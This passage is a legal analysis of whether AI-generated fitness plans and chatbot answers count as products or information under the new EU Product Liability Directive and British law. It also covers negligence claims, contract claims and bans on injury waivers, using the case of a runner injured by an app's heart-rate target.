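A reader sued the newspaper publisher Krone-Verlag over wrong health advice and lost in two courts. Austria's Supreme Court then asked the EU Court of Justice whether a newspaper containing such advice was a defective product under the EU's 1985 product liability law. On 10 June 2021 the Court ruled that it was not, because the advice was a service and the newspaper was only its medium. The mistake did not concern the newspaper's presentation or use, so the publisher, printer and author were not strictly liable. The Court left open claims based on fault or contract.

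The result is close to that of the American mushroom encyclopedia case. Mantrov thinks the Court was right, and explains that a newspaper could still be defective if its ink or paper caused a skin reaction. In his reading, it doesn't matter whether the publisher had editorial control over the advice. Machnikowski, in *Product Liability for Information products?* (2022), agrees with the result but not with all of the arguments for it.

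### Is a generated plan information or the working of software?

Both sides in a dispute over a generated plan can rely on Recital 13 of the new Directive. Under the recital, software is a product however it is supplied, but information, including the content of media files and e-books, is not. The Directive's binding definition of a product includes software and does not mention information, but a court will probably use the recital to interpret that definition.

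The app company would argue that a training plan is a list of runs and dates that could equally appear in an e-book, and that the user reads it and decides whether to run. Mantrov expected the horseradish case to have the same result under the draft new Directive, whether the newspaper was printed or electronic. The company could add that the Directive does not cover services as such, so a human coach who emailed the woman an identical plan would not be strictly liable. If every chatbot answer were treated as the operation of a product, a developer could be strictly liable for a sentence that a newspaper could print without that risk.

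The woman would reply that a newspaper prints advice somebody has already written, while her plan did not exist until the program calculated it from her answers. Recital 13 describes software as able to cause damage "through its execution", which fits what happened to her. If the Austrian reader had used an app to time the horseradish treatment, and it had counted hours instead of minutes, it would be odd to call that fault wrong information rather than a defect in the timer. A heart-rate target that her app calculates, displays during a run and compares with her pulse is much more like the timer than the newspaper column.

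She could also cite the Directive's rule that a digital service counts as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the service is under the manufacturer's control. The Directive's examples include live traffic data in a navigation system and a health-monitoring service that uses a product's sensors to track physical activity. Traffic data is information that a driver can ignore, yet the Directive treats its supply as part of the product because it affects safety. The company could answer that tracking exercise is different from prescribing it. But when a watch measures a user's pulse and then prompts her to speed up, the prompt seems at least as closely connected to her safety as traffic data is to a driver's.

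The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* considers whether claims like those in current American litigation could succeed in Europe. It treats "mere information" as a special case and distinguishes several routes to liability. One covers software that a company uses to supply a digital service, such as a server program that writes exercise plans. Another covers a service related to software that is itself a product, such as online coaching linked to a running app. An injured user could try either route if a court refused to treat the plan itself as a product.

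As in the United States, the woman's strongest product claim concerns her heart-rate target, though the software also seems faulty because it didn't ask about medication or cap her long run. The company would have a stronger defence if she had been hurt by following a general article about marathon training in the app, because such an article is hard to distinguish from an e-book.

Chatbots are the most difficult case because an LLM computes every word it writes. If the rule covered anything a program calculates, almost nothing a chatbot writes would count as information. A court could instead ask whether the software used a person's details to produce an instruction for that person. A half-marathon plan based on a runner's age and recent runs would then count as the working of software, while a general answer about how beta blockers work would count as information. This rule would fit the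 Directive's purpose fairly well, but no court has adopted it.

Only the Court of Justice can settle the question for the whole EU, and that could take years. Its ruling on the horseradish column came almost four and a half years after the column appeared. If a ruling took that long after an injury in early 2027, it would come in 2031.

### Claims based on fault

If a court decides that the plan is only information, the injured user can still sue for negligence under national law. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. On 11 February 2025 it announced that it was withdrawing the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, according to IADC's *EU Updates on Liability for AI and Software*. Taylor Wessing's *New product liability risks for AI products* explains that the proposal would have covered purely financial losses and claims by companies,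 which the new product rules do not cover.

The withdrawal probably makes little difference to an injured runner. The proposal's disclosure rules applied to high-risk AI, which does not include ordinary fitness coaching. The proposal would also have let courts presume that a company's carelessness caused its AI system's output, but the runner would still have had to prove that the output injured her, which is the hardest part of a claim over a stress fracture.

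Negligence law varies by country. In Germany, a person who carelessly injures someone must pay compensation. In a 1968 case about contaminated poultry vaccine, the country's highest civil court held that once a claimant has proved a product defect, the manufacturer must show that it was not careless. An app user could ask a court to apply the same rule to software.

Under Austria's Civil Code, an expert who gives careless advice for a reward is liable for the harm it causes, while other advisers are liable only if they knowingly cause harm. A company that charges for "coaching" looks like the first kind of adviser. The maker of a free chatbot could argue that it receives no reward, though a court might decide that it benefits in other ways, such as from users' data.

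The new Directive's ban on waivers does not cover these negligence claims, but other laws limit such waivers. The EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993 lists terms that may be unfair, including those that exclude liability for a consumer's death or injury, and an unfair term does not bind the consumer. German law goes further and voids standard terms that exclude liability for negligent bodily injury. The EU list also includes some terms that force consumers into arbitration, so European users are less likely than Americans to lose the right to sue in court.

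### Software under Britain's 1987 Act

Great Britain's strict liability rules are in the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the EU's old law. The Act defines a product as goods or electricity and does not mention software. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), a dispute over faulty software for a local tax, an appeal judge thought that a disk containing a program was goods but the program alone was not.

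However, in *Software Incubator v Computer Associates* (2021), a British case about sales agents, the Court of Justice held that software a customer downloads and may use permanently can count as goods. The case concerned a different law, though, and most training apps give users only a subscription.

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts backed by the Ministry of Justice, published a statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The statement does not bind courts. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce concluded that strict liability typically applies only to AI inside a tangible product. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* also reports that pure software is unlikely to count as goods.

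The woman would therefore have a better strict liability claim if the coaching software had come installed on a watch she bought than if she had downloaded it to her phone. This distinction is hard to defend, because her injury would be the same. A runner in Northern Ireland may soon have stronger rights than one in England, because Northern Ireland must also implement the new EU Directive by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

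### The Law Commission's review

The Law Commission, a public body that recommends legal reforms, is reviewing the 1987 Act. Its terms of reference, *Product Liability* (2025), describe the Act as "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. The Commission's public consultation runs from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, and it expects to publish its final report in late 2027. Parliament would then have to approve any change to the law.

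The Law Commission's provisional proposals, listed on its project page *Product liability*, would include software and AI systems in the definition of a product and count a download as supply. Courts could presume a defect where a claimant faced exceptional difficulty with evidence, which sounds stricter than the EU's "excessive difficulties". The Commission also proposes new rules on psychiatric harm and a "risk-sharing mechanism" for cases with exceptional evidential problems.

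These proposals would remove the difference between the watch and the phone. A new British law would still need to distinguish software from information, or courts would face the same dispute over generated plans as in the EU.

### Negligence and contract claims in Britain

For now, negligence is the main claim for someone hurt by a free app. SCL reports that the Taskforce thinks developers of AI applications with a narrow purpose may often owe a duty of care. It thinks makers of general-purpose models will usually be less exposed to liability when others use the models in unforeseeable or poorly tested ways. A running app fits well in the narrow-purpose category. A chatbot that writes a plan directly for a user falls somewhere between the two, but its developer would struggle to argue that this use was unforeseeable.

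English law also gives sports bodies less protection than California gives coaches. In *Watson v British Boxing Board of Control* (2000), the Court of Appeal held the sport's governing body liable for a boxer's brain damage because it had not required adequate medical care at ringside. The boxer did not have to show that the Board was reckless. Boxers relied on the Board's rules for their safety, much as runners rely on an app's limits.

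English courts normally apply much the same test of causation as American ones. According to Mills & Reeve, the Taskforce sees no reason why courts couldn't relax this test in AI cases where applying it is impractical, as they sometimes do when several causes contribute to a harm. The firm adds that people who use AI for non-commercial purposes are less likely to be found negligent, which would help a runner accused of trusting her app too much.

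A paying user may have a stronger claim in contract. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, digital content that a trader sells to a consumer must be of satisfactory quality, and safety is one aspect of quality. The user would not have to prove carelessness or show that the content counts as goods. The company might argue that it sold a coaching service, which requires only reasonable care and skill, or that an ordinary plan is satisfactory even if it doesn't suit everyone.

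### Britain's ban on injury waivers

The Consumer Rights Act also prevents a business from using a contract term or notice to exclude or limit its liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence. The ban is absolute, so a waiver that a Californian court would enforce against a runner would not protect the company in Britain. The company also cannot argue that she accepted the risk just because she agreed to or knew about the waiver. The 1987 Act contains a similar ban for strict liability claims, which would protect the owner of a defective watch.

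Even with the ban, an injured user must prove negligence to hold the company liable, and a court can reduce her compensation if she was careless.
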